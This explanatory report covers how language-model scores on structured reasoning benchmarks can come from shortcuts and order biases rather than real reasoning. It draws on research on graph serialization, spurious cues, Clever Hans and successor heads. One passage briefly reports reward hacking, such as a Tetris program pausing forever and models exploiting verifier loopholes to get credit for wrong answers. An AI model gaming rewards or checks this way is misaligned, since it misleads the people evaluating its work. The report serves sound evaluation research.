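# Shortcut learning and order bias in tests of structured reasoning by language models

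## What structured reasoning tests are and how language models take them

A structured reasoning benchmark is a set of problems built from an explicit structure (a network of connections, an ordering, or a set of rules) whose answers a program can compute or check. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draw conclusions that take several steps. A high score doesn't always show this ability, because a model can reach right answers through a shortcut, a rule that works on the test as built but fails once some surface pattern in the test is gone. The order of items can be one such pattern, since models tend to predict items in the orders that were common in their training text, and test items sometimes come in those orders.

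### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called next-token prediction, produces everything a model writes, including solutions to logic puzzles. The input is a single string, with no separate channel for the facts of a puzzle, so two write-ups of the same problem are different inputs and may get different answers. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for problems about networks.

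The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then trained on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The model learns grammar and facts from this text, as well as the habits of the people who wrote it.

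Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. In the supervised kind, each text is a question with a worked solution, and the model learns to imitate the solution token by token. *Native Reasoning Models* gives the objective in its standard form. For a solution made of tokens t₁ to t_N and a question x, training raises

log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_N | x, t₁, …, t_N₋₁).

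Every token of the example counts in that sum, the incidental ones as much as the ones that carry the argument.

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers works differently, and *TRON* (2026) describes it as a central recipe for improving reasoning. Here the model writes its own attempts and a program marks them. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program gave each one a reward for a correct final answer (and a further one for keeping to the required layout), and the training procedure compared each reward with the rest of its group:

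advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and only the reward for correctness is counted, the mean reward is 0.25, and each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. During this training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

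An attempt that reached the right answer through a bad argument or a lucky regularity in the problem received the same reward as a sound one. Still, the text the model wrote before its answers grew steadily longer, up to thousands of tokens, and came to include checking and backtracking.

In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the machine-learning author Raschka defines a "reasoning model" as one that outputs this written-out working, an intermediate trace that goes through the task step by step, and adds that most current language models qualify. Developers can train a model to adjust how much it writes by penalizing each token, heavily when the prompt asks for low effort and lightly or not at all when it asks for high effort. Some models can also skip the trace altogether. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family, was trained on a mixture of prompts with the trace switched on and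 off, because the mixture did better than leaving it off throughout.

A test score therefore applies to a model at a particular effort setting. OpenAI's developer guide lists settings from "none" to "max", but GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it recommends for most reasoning work, does not accept "none", so outside researchers cannot test it with reasoning turned off. The company's interface doesn't show the reasoning tokens either, so researchers have to infer from the answer how the model reached it.

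### What a benchmark measures

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that researchers mostly judge reasoning from outputs because the internal workings of large models remain hard to interpret. This report concerns what the survey calls formal reasoning, the explicit handling of symbols by rules, as in logic, mathematics and code.

A benchmark gives that ability a numerical score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each one as a task plus a scoring method, which together stand in for what someone wants to measure. They can represent it well or poorly. Models have improved a great deal on ZebraLogic, a formal reasoning test made up of logic-grid puzzles (who lives in which house, who owns which pet). Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scored 80.1%, against 13.3% for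 an earlier Olmo model of the same size that did not write out long reasoning. The two models also differ in their training data, so the written-out reasoning can't explain the whole difference.

### Graphs, and two ways to write one down

Many structured problems are about graphs. A graph in this sense has nothing to do with charts: it is a set of points, called nodes, and a set of connections between pairs of them, called edges. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. Here is a graph with five nodes and five edges, written as an edge list, which simply names the pairs:

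(A, B), (A, C), (B, D), (C, D), (D, E)

The same graph can also take the form of an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever an edge joins the two:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The letters are arbitrary. Renaming A to C, B to E, C to A, D to B and E to D turns the edge list into (C, E), (C, A), (E, B), (A, B), (B, D). The text is different, but the network is still a ring of four nodes with a fifth attached to one of them. A question about the route from A to E becomes one about the route from C to D, and its answer changes only in the names.

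Turning a graph into text is called serialization, and it can be done in many ways. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) named nodes with integers, letters, common first names and characters from television series, and wrote edges as bracketed pairs, as arrows or as statements that two people are friends. The choice made a large difference to the accuracy of models at that time. When asked which nodes were connected to a given node, Google's PaLM 62B was right 19.8% of the time if the prompt listed edges as bracketed pairs and 53.8% if it listed each node with its neighbours. Both prompts used integers as node names. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the difference to the second layout putting the relevant facts next to each other.

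### How a program makes a problem

Programs generate almost all of these problems. *RLVE* (2025), a system that generates problems for training, divides the work into three parts: a generator that samples each problem, a template that turns it into text, and a verifier program that decides whether an answer counts as correct. A difficulty setting controls the generator. In a sorting task, for example, a higher setting produces a longer list of numbers.

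For a graph problem, the generator can use the method that Wang, Feng and colleagues used to build the NLGraph benchmark in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (2023). Given a number of nodes n and a probability p, it puts an edge between each pair of nodes with probability p. Five nodes make ten pairs, so p = 0.5 gives five edges on average, the number in the graph above. The generator then picks two nodes, say A and E. A search program works outward from A, reaching B and C after one step, D after two and E after three. The template writes out the edges and adds "What is a shortest path from A to E?"

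In an ordering problem, a model might have to give a possible finishing order for a race in which Mia finished before Tom, Tom before Ravi, and Ana before Ravi. This is a graph problem, with people as nodes and each "before" as a directed edge. Ravi must come last and Mia must precede Tom, but Ana can finish anywhere ahead of Ravi, so there are three correct orders.

In a small rule-based deduction problem, the premises might be that every wug is a dax, every dax is blue, and Rex is a wug, and the question is whether Rex is blue. The program that computes the answer starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose condition holds, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here it derives first that Rex is a dax and then that Rex is blue. Because "wug" and "dax" are nonsense words, general knowledge, such as facts about real animals, doesn't help.

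### Scoring

The simplest way to score an answer is exact match, which requires the answer to be identical to a stored one. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score. Exact match works for the question about Rex but not for the race, where two of the three correct orders would be marked wrong. It also doesn't work for the shortest path from A to E, because A–B–D–E and A–C–D–E are equally short. *ReSyn* (2026), another system for generating problems, therefore stores a verifier with each question instead of a reference answer. For the path question, the verifier would check that the answer starts at A, ends at E, uses only edges in the graph and has three steps.

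Yes/no questions are easy to score but also easy to guess. If half the correct answers are "yes", random guessing scores 50% on average, so that is the baseline for judging a model's score. A model that solves a share k of the items and guesses at random on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/2 on average, so a score of 70% corresponds to solving only 40% of the items. In their test of whether two nodes are connected, Wang and colleagues kept the baseline at 50% by discarding surplus items until half the pairs were connected.

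### Why designers like generated problems

A published set of fixed questions becomes less reliable over time because its items leak into the text on which developers train later models, and a model may then reproduce an answer it has seen. A generator can make new items on demand. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators built for this reason. It also notes that a program can check every answer without human judgment and that the designer can raise the difficulty. When the settings changed from easy to hard, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on graph problems dropped by 33.8%, which a fixed test of medium difficulty would not have shown.

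The library also has what Stojanovski and colleagues call stylistic parameters, such as variable names and number formats, which are meant to vary the presentation without affecting the difficulty. They plainly don't affect the difficulty for an ordinary algorithm, but the PaLM results on edge layouts are a reason to check whether the same is true for a language model before assuming it.

Fresh items protect a test against memorised answers, but any regularity in the generator's output will appear in the new items too, so a model can still exploit it. Developers now use the same kind of generator to make practice problems for reinforcement learning, where a regularity that helps a model reach the right answer also helps it get the reward.

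### Confounds

A confound is something other than the ability under test that also changes the score. Some confounds lower the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a particular format, which is itself hard for some models, so a model could solve the problem and still be marked wrong. Other confounds raise the score by making the right answer easier to get than the designer assumed.

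Generators produce the second kind without anyone intending it. A program has to fix many details that the problem leaves open, such as what the nodes are called, which fact comes first and how often the answer is "yes", and it fixes them the same way every time.

In one task, Fatemi and colleagues asked whether a graph contains a cycle, a path that returns to its starting point without retracing an edge (A–B–D–C–A in the graph above). They drew the graphs at random. A graph with n nodes can have at most n − 1 edges without containing a cycle, and random graphs easily exceed that limit. With ten nodes and p = 0.5, the average is 22.5 edges and the limit is nine. As a result, 81.96% of their graphs had a cycle. PaLM 62B, asked directly with no worked examples, averaged 76.0%, less than it would have scored by answering "yes" every time. On graphs that consist of a single line of nodes, and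 so never have a cycle, its accuracy was 5.9%.

Balancing the answers solves that problem but not subtler ones. Wang and colleagues balanced their connectivity questions, but how often the prompt mentioned a node remained a cue, because a node with many edges appears many times in the text and is also more likely to be connected to any other node. Performance dropped by more than 40% on two special sets of graphs, chains and cliques (groups in which every node shares an edge with every other), and Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had been relying on this cue.

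Numbering can also reveal an answer. Herbst and colleagues examined Erdős, a large collection of graph problems for training and testing. One of its tasks uses graphs whose nodes fall into two groups, with edges running only between the groups. In the correct solutions, the first group was always nodes 1 to x and the second was everything after x. This is probably because a program that builds such a graph creates one group, then the other, and numbers the nodes as it goes. The pattern is visible only when many items are compared.

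## What counts as a shortcut

In the Erdős task just described, a model can find the two groups by cutting a numbered list in the right place, without working them out from the edges. This method stops working when someone renumbers the nodes. The standard account of such methods comes from research on image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules that a neural network might learn into four sets, each inside the one before.

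### From all possible rules to the intended one

Their example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right.

The largest set contains every possible decision rule, meaning any way of getting from a picture to an answer. Most are useless, such as a rule that answers "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which fails because the moons have white pixels too.

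Only some rules give the right answers on the training pictures, and some of these fail on new ones. A rule that stored each training picture with its label, for instance, would have no basis for labelling a new picture. Researchers call this overfitting, and they check for it by testing on pictures held back from training.

The third set contains the rules that also pass this test. The held-back pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so they have the same regularities. This makes it an "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) test. At least three rules get the held-back pictures right. One goes by shape, another by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), and another by position. You therefore can't tell from the score which rule the network is using.

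To find out whether their simple three-layer network used shape or position, Geirhos and colleagues tested it on pictures in which the two were no longer correlated. It did no better than random guessing, so it had been relying on position. Shape is the intended solution, the only member of the innermost set in this example, and would have worked on the new pictures too. In this scheme, a shortcut is a rule that passes a test drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on a test that differs systematically from that data.

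Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people intended the model to learn, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Nothing in the training pictures makes shape the right rule and position the wrong one. It also depends on which new test is used. Pictures with stars and moons of random sizes would expose a model that counts pixels but not one that uses position, so a model that passes one test may still be using a shortcut that a different test would reveal.

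### Clever Hans and Morgan's Canon

People tend to skip this kind of check when a score is good. They assume that a system that performs like a human must be doing the task the way a human does, a mistake Geirhos and colleagues call the "same strategy assumption." The best-known counterexample is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people questioning him.

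Clever Hans, a horse who performed in Germany in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic, read and tell the time, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), described the experiments that explained how he did it. Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% of the time when the questioner didn't. Pfungst also fitted him with large blinders. Wearing them, Hans got 2 of 35 questions right when he couldn't see the questioner and 89% of 56 right when he could, so discomfort from the blinders couldn't account for the failures.

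Pfungst eventually noticed that people involuntarily bent forward a little after asking Hans a question, then jerked their heads up slightly when his taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping when they bent forward and stopped when their heads jerked up. This worked for any question as long as somebody in view knew the answer, so a longer or harder exam of the same kind would not have exposed his reliance on these cues.

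In 1903 another psychologist, Lloyd Morgan, advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues apply this principle, Morgan's Canon, to machine learning. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its score. That puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but Geirhos and colleagues don't deny that networks can acquire high-level abilities. Showing that a particular model uses a shortcut still takes evidence, just as Pfungst had to find the conditions under which Hans failed.

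### Two early cases in language

In 2019, two teams found that tests of language understanding contained cues that let models answer correctly without the understanding being tested. The models they studied were far smaller than today's. The best known was Google's BERT, which researchers trained further on each test's own examples.

One test gave a model a claim and a reason, and asked which of two further statements connected them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this score suspicious because the task requires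 knowledge of the world that the model had not been given.

One cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items it appeared in only one of the two statements, and that statement was correct in 61% of those items. Following this cue and guessing on the other items would score about 57% (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5), so "not" alone can't explain BERT's 77%. Better evidence of a shortcut is that BERT still scored 71% when it saw only the two candidate statements, without the claim and reason needed to understand the argument.

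Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated, which makes the other statement the correct one. A rule that uses only the two statements picks the same statement for the original and the copy, so it gets exactly one of them right. BERT's best score on this version was 53%.

The other case concerned inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right just by checking that all the words of the conclusion appear in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models did so, because a widely used training set contained 2,158 examples that fitted this rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They wrote examples where the rule fails, such as "The actor was paid by the judge", which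 contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but doesn't imply it.

Four models, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on these examples, although guessing would have given 50%. Scores this far below chance show that the models were following a rule that gave the wrong answer. They also did well on the original test, so they were not simply answering "yes" to everything.

### Which features should not predict the answer

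It seems obvious that the word "not" shouldn't reveal which statement completes an argument. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turned this intuition into a definition. In a competency problem, no single feature tells you anything about the answer. If the answer y is either 0 or 1, and each feature xᵢ (say, a particular word) is either present or absent, the condition is

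p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every feature i.

Gardner and colleagues consider any correlation between a single word and the answer spurious, even the one between "amazing" and praise, because a competent reader would look at what surrounds the word. Four short reviews form a dataset without such correlations: "was great" and "wasn't awful", which are positive, and "wasn't great" and "was awful", which are negative. Each word occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so only the combination of words determines the answer.

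Real datasets violate the condition, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of how this happens. Suppose someone drafts a balanced set of reviews but throws away a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing", perhaps because they sound odd. Among the remaining reviews with that word, the share of positive ones is

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.5, a batch of 100 positive and 100 negative drafts shrinks to 100 positive and 50 negative. A model that answers "positive" whenever it sees "amazing" is now right two-thirds of the time.

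Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't remove the bias, because the share stays the same, but it does make a small bias easier to detect. The test statistic for an observed share p̂ in n examples is z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n). If r is only 0.1, the share is 52.6%. That gives a z of about 0.5 in 100 examples, which could easily be chance. In 10,000 examples, z is about 5.3, which is very unlikely to be chance. When Gardner and colleagues applied a version of this test to SNLI, a large inference dataset, many words failed it, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near".

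Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argued that the definition covers very different kinds of correlation. If 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative, the word "pizza" is informative because it helps predict the answer. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review doesn't turn praise into criticism, so the answer is invariant to the food. The word "delicious" is also informative, but replacing it with "disappointing" does change the answer. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail wherever people prefer sushi, so relying on "delicious" is safer, although negation can still mislead the model.

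A word can predict the answer without affecting it, as "pizza" does, or affect the answer without predicting it, as "great" does in the four tiny reviews. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone can't identify the harmful correlations, because someone has to know which changes to a text should not affect the answer. He suggests focusing on features that predict the answer even though changing them should not change it.

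That knowledge is hard to write down in full for ordinary language. It is easier for structured benchmarks, because their designers know how the generator computes the answer. For instance, the answer to a graph problem doesn't depend on what the nodes are called, so names that help predict it are the kind of feature that concerns Eisenstein.

### Cues that belong to the problem itself

Other cues are much harder to separate from the problem. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used generated logic problems like the earlier one about Rex the wug, each with some facts, some if-then rules and a statement that may or may not follow. They first showed that BERT could solve these problems in principle. To do this, they set its internal numbers by hand so that each layer carried out a step of deduction, and this version was right every time on problems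 of up to ten steps.

They then trained BERT in the normal way, on problems from a generator that chose the facts and rules first and then worked out the answer. BERT correctly answered 95.5% of new six-step problems from this generator, but only 57.3% of six-step problems from another generator, which chose the answers first and then wrote rules to fit them. Either generator can produce any problem of this type, so a model that had learned to deduce should have done well on both.

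Part of the explanation is that the number of rules predicts the answer. In the training generator's output, the statement followed from the premises in 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. Provable statements tend to be more common where there are more rules, because an extra rule can make a statement provable but never make a provable one unprovable. Zhang and colleagues balanced the training problems so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in problems with up to 80 rules. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on the other generator's six-step problems, up from 57.3%. It relied less on the number of rules but still hadn't learned to deduce reliably.

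Balancing several cues at once quickly becomes expensive. If the answer is "true" for a share p of some group of problems, the designer has to generate roughly 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many problems to find enough "false" ones. The cost rises steeply as the cues combine:

| Problems with | Share "true" | Times as many problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average statement length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
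| the same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The length of a statement here is the number of properties it mentions. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless other such statistics, some too complicated for anyone to think of, so nobody can remove them all.

Under Eisenstein's criterion, the number of rules would not count as a spurious feature, because adding a rule can change the answer. A model that answers by counting rules is still taking a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because its success doesn't carry over to problems from another generator. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes spurious features that don't affect the answer from those that do, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

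Order cues are easier to deal with. With little effort, a designer can make names and the order of facts independent of the answer by assigning the names at random and shuffling the facts. A benchmark can therefore exclude cues its designer has thought of, but not every possible cue.

### What to keep separate from shortcuts

A model that has memorised a test item also gets it right without solving it. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning in people with a student who learns a chapter by heart, but in their scheme a memorised answer is closer to overfitting, because it is useless on a new item from the same source. A tester can therefore distinguish memorisation from a shortcut by using new items from the same generator, which lower only a score that comes from memory.

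When a model uses a shortcut, we can predict which items it will get wrong and what it will answer, as in the example of the actor and the judge. Random errors, by contrast, are not concentrated in any particular kind of item.

Legitimate heuristics are harder to separate from shortcuts because they also skip work. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on sums of the form (a − b) × c, where the answer is the remainder after division by 38. If c is 0, the answer is always 0, so there is no need to work out a − b. If c is 19, the answer is 0 when a − b is even and 19 when it is odd, so a model that skips the subtraction can get the answer wrong. The paper counts both values of c as shortcut features, and found that models skipped the middle step more often when such values appeared. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models carry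 out multi-step reasoning, gives a similar example in which models often treat the order of operations as irrelevant, which is valid for addition but not for subtraction.

In reward hacking, a system gets credit for something that doesn't do the task, such as a Tetris program that paused the game forever to avoid losing. Geirhos and colleagues treat this as a form of shortcut learning, and *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) includes verifier loopholes in its definition of shortcut reasoning. However, a model that exploits a cue gives correct answers on the test, whereas one that exploits a faulty verifier can get credit for wrong ones.

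Models can also pick up cues from the prompt. A user can put a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model infers the task from them without further training, which is called in-context learning. If the answer to most of the examples is "A", the model becomes more likely to answer "A" to the real question. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models were more likely to exploit such patterns in classification and extraction tasks. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls these shortcuts "acquired" and calls those a model has regardless of the examples "instinctive". A preference for alphabetical order that came from the training text would be instinctive. Changing the examples in the prompt helps show which kind of shortcut a model is using.

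### A hard case: questions about the ends of a chain

Suppose Amy, Ben, Cal, Dan and Eve stand in a line, in that order from the front. The prompt gives the four comparisons between neighbours in shuffled order: Cal is in front of Dan, Amy is in front of Ben, Dan is in front of Eve, and Ben is in front of Cal. The model has to say whether Amy is in front of Eve.

A model can answer correctly without using the obvious method of linking the comparisons into a chain. Amy is mentioned in only one comparison, where she is the person in front, so a model that finds it and answers "yes" is right. The same lookup would work in a line of a thousand people. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) point out that their own ordering test, which asks only about the two ends, allows this lookup, and they call it a shortcut.

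Whether this counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the model does. It might check that no premise puts anyone in front of Amy, and conclude that she is first and therefore in front of Eve. Given that everyone stands in a single line, this deduction is valid, just as it is valid to answer 0 when c is 0. Or the model might take any premise that mentions the person in question and go by that person's place in it, without further checks. If asked whether Dan is in front of Ben, this model may find "Dan is in front of Eve" and wrongly say yes. Both methods score 100% on a test that asks only about the ends of the line.

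For Geirhos and colleagues, the unchecked lookup is a shortcut if the test designer wanted to measure chaining, because it passes the test but fails on questions about people in the middle of the line. If the designer only wanted to know whether a model can use a premise to identify who is at the end of the line, the lookup is a good solution.

No single word is a shortcut under the criterion of Gardner and colleagues, because with random names and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, no word predicts the answer. A combination of the question and one premise does predict it, and Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what to count as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. The premise isn't a shortcut under Eisenstein's criterion either, since Amy's place in it is part of what makes the answer correct.

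By contrast, *Opening the Black Box* defines shortcuts by the model's internal process. By that definition, even the valid deduction might count as a shortcut, because the model never works out the steps between Amy and Eve.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in another sense, for a solution that is exactly right but takes far fewer steps than the obvious procedure. Suppose a light is off at first, and you are given a thousand instructions to flip the switch or leave it alone. You can find out whether the light ends up on by checking whether the number of flips is odd, without following the light through every instruction. Such a shortcut is sound in principle, but the ones the networks learned did poorly on unfamiliar inputs, including sequences of new lengths, so perfect accuracy within a test didn't mean that a network had learned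 the general rule.

For judging a benchmark, the most sensible labels are "shortcut" for the unchecked lookup and "legitimate heuristic" for the valid deduction. The lookup works only because the questions are always about the people at the ends, which is a regularity of the test rather than of ordering. A designer can remove that regularity by asking about people in the middle, such as Ben and Dan. Each of them appears once in front of someone and once behind someone, so no single premise about either one reliably gives the right answer.

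Psychologists used the same remedy in studies of children. If a child learns that rod A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is always the long one and C never is, so the child can compare them without using B. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (Zentall, 2023) describes how Bryant and Trabasso avoided this by using five rods, teaching children the four neighbouring pairs and then asking about B and D. Children as young as four answered correctly. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* explains that researchers also regard B and D as the crucial pair in animal experiments, because each has been the rewarded choice as often as the unrewarded one.

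Pigeons and even fish pass this version, which led some researchers to look for a simpler explanation. One proposal was that B becomes attractive by appearing next to A, which always brings a reward. Pigeons still preferred B when an experiment evened out that advantage. Zentall nevertheless thinks that simple models based on the history of rewards fit most of the published data, and that we don't need to assume the birds reason about the order.

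## How training gives models a preference for some orders

A language model may be biased towards a path through nodes A, B and C, regardless of the graph's edges, because A, B, C is a familiar sequence. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how training creates this preference. They have tested some by changing the training text and inferred others from patterns in the scores.

### The different things called order bias

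"Order" can refer to several features of a problem or of the text a model learned from:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Label order | The shortest path in a graph is A–B–C–D. After relabelling, the same path is C–A–D–B. |
| Statement order | A prompt gives "Amy is in front of Ben" before "Ben is in front of Cal", or the other way round. |
| Direction | The training text names a director and then her film. A user names the film and asks for the director. |
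| Option position | The correct choice in a multiple-choice question comes first, or last. |
| Step order | A worked solution puts the final answer after the working, or before it. |

A model may be sensitive to one kind of order but not to another, so evidence about direction or step order may not apply to alphabetical node names.

The sequence in which developers give a model its training examples can also affect learning, though this is separate from order bias, which concerns the arrangement of items inside each text. In *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, An, Imani and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, for 50,000 training steps on multiplication problems whose worked steps ran backwards, then switched to the same kind of problem with the steps in their normal order. The model learned the normal order much more slowly than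 a copy trained on it from the start.

### Frequency in the training text

The simplest proposal is that models favour common sequences because pretraining rewards them for predicting common sequences. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, worked out why this should affect even tasks with a single right answer. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

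P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the problem, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In a task with one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so the second should make no difference. But a trained model only estimates these probabilities and leaves a little probability on wrong answers, so the second factor can still affect which answer it gives.

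Suppose a model solving a graph problem has written "A, B" as the start of a path, and the only edge onwards from B goes to F. To use invented numbers, say the model's reading of the edges favours F over C by 9 to 1, but C is 20 times as common as F after "A, B" in ordinary text. The combined odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of C, the wrong answer. If the model's reading of the edges favoured F by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would favour F. The theory therefore predicts that familiar orders matter most where a model is unsure. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should look as if they computed the two factors separately, not that they actually do so.

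They tested the idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded only 13% correctly when the answer was a jumble like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", although the decoding procedure is the same.

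Task frequency also mattered. Of the 25 possible shifts, 1, 3 and 13 are much more common than the rest in C4, a public collection of web text used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but below 3% on each of the 22 rarer shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. Accuracy didn't always rise with frequency, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4 and GPT-4 did worse on it than on 1 or 3.

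The experiment closest to label order was a sorting task. McCoy and colleagues asked the models to put lists of words in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, and lists of numbers in ascending or descending order. They also counted how often C4 mentions each kind of ordering:

| Order | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 95,942 | 76% | 80% |
| Reverse alphabetical | 629 | 15% | 32% |
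| Ascending | 21,562 | 66% | 82% |
| Descending | 31,378 | 58% | 80% |

The results for sorting numbers suggest that sorting backwards isn't hard in itself. The models had trouble only with reverse alphabetical order, which is rare in text. In one published example, GPT-4 sorted a list of 13 words into reverse alphabetical order and got most of it right, but in the middle it wrote "evergreen, exalted, flagrant", which is in forward order.

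This is still a correlation across four kinds of sorting. Nobody changed the training text, and words differ from numbers in other ways. The counts also measure how often people name an order, not how often they write lists in it. Half of the word-sorting prompts asked for alphabetical order, so it was the right answer to those questions. In a graph problem, the names are irrelevant and the edges determine the answer, so a preference for alphabetical order would have to influence the model despite the edges. The sorting results make such an effect plausible but don't test it.

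This bias persisted in an early model trained to write out long reasoning, even though such training rewards correct answers as well as likely text. The same team tested the model, OpenAI's o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It did much better than older models on rare tasks and sorted words about equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. The team suspected that the lists had become too easy to show a difference, so they made new ones in which every word began with "i". On these lists, the model did better at alphabetical order. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

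When o1-preview formed acronyms, it used far more hidden reasoning tokens with the second letters of words than with the first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same (99.9% and 100%). A familiar order can therefore make a problem easier for a model without changing its score. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias survives because the model also predicts its reasoning token by token, and because a model comparing several lines of reasoning may prefer the one that ends in a more plausible answer. The version they tested dates from September 2024, several generations of models ago, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Easy tests can still hide an order bias, because accuracy can't reveal a difference in difficulty when a model scores near 100% on both orders.

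### Components that continue a sequence

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found a component in language models that promotes the next item in a familiar sequence. Most language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads, small units that each take information from some earlier tokens and use it to adjust the prediction of the next one. A successor head takes in a token such as "Monday" and raises the score of "Tuesday".

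To find these heads, Gould and colleagues collected tokens from eight sequences, including numbers, days, months and the letters A to Z. They passed each token through the model's first layers and then through a single head, and checked which items in the same sequence the head's output favoured. A head got "Monday" right if it favoured "Tuesday" over every other day. They called it a successor head if it got more than half of all the tokens right. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families.

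To test whether the model relies on a head that can do this, Gould and colleagues took 64 passages containing numbered or lettered lists, such as one that has an item "(A)" and stops just before the "B" of "(B)". They replaced the contribution of one head at a time with its average contribution and measured how far the score of the correct next token fell. In all 64 passages, the score fell most when they replaced the contribution of Pythia-1.4B's successor head.

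They also found that successor heads favour later items over earlier ones. Given a word like "third", the head boosts "fourth" most, but also gives higher scores to the words after "fourth" than to "first" or "second". In a graph problem, a head like this would push the model to choose paths through names that come later in the alphabet, even where the next letter isn't available.

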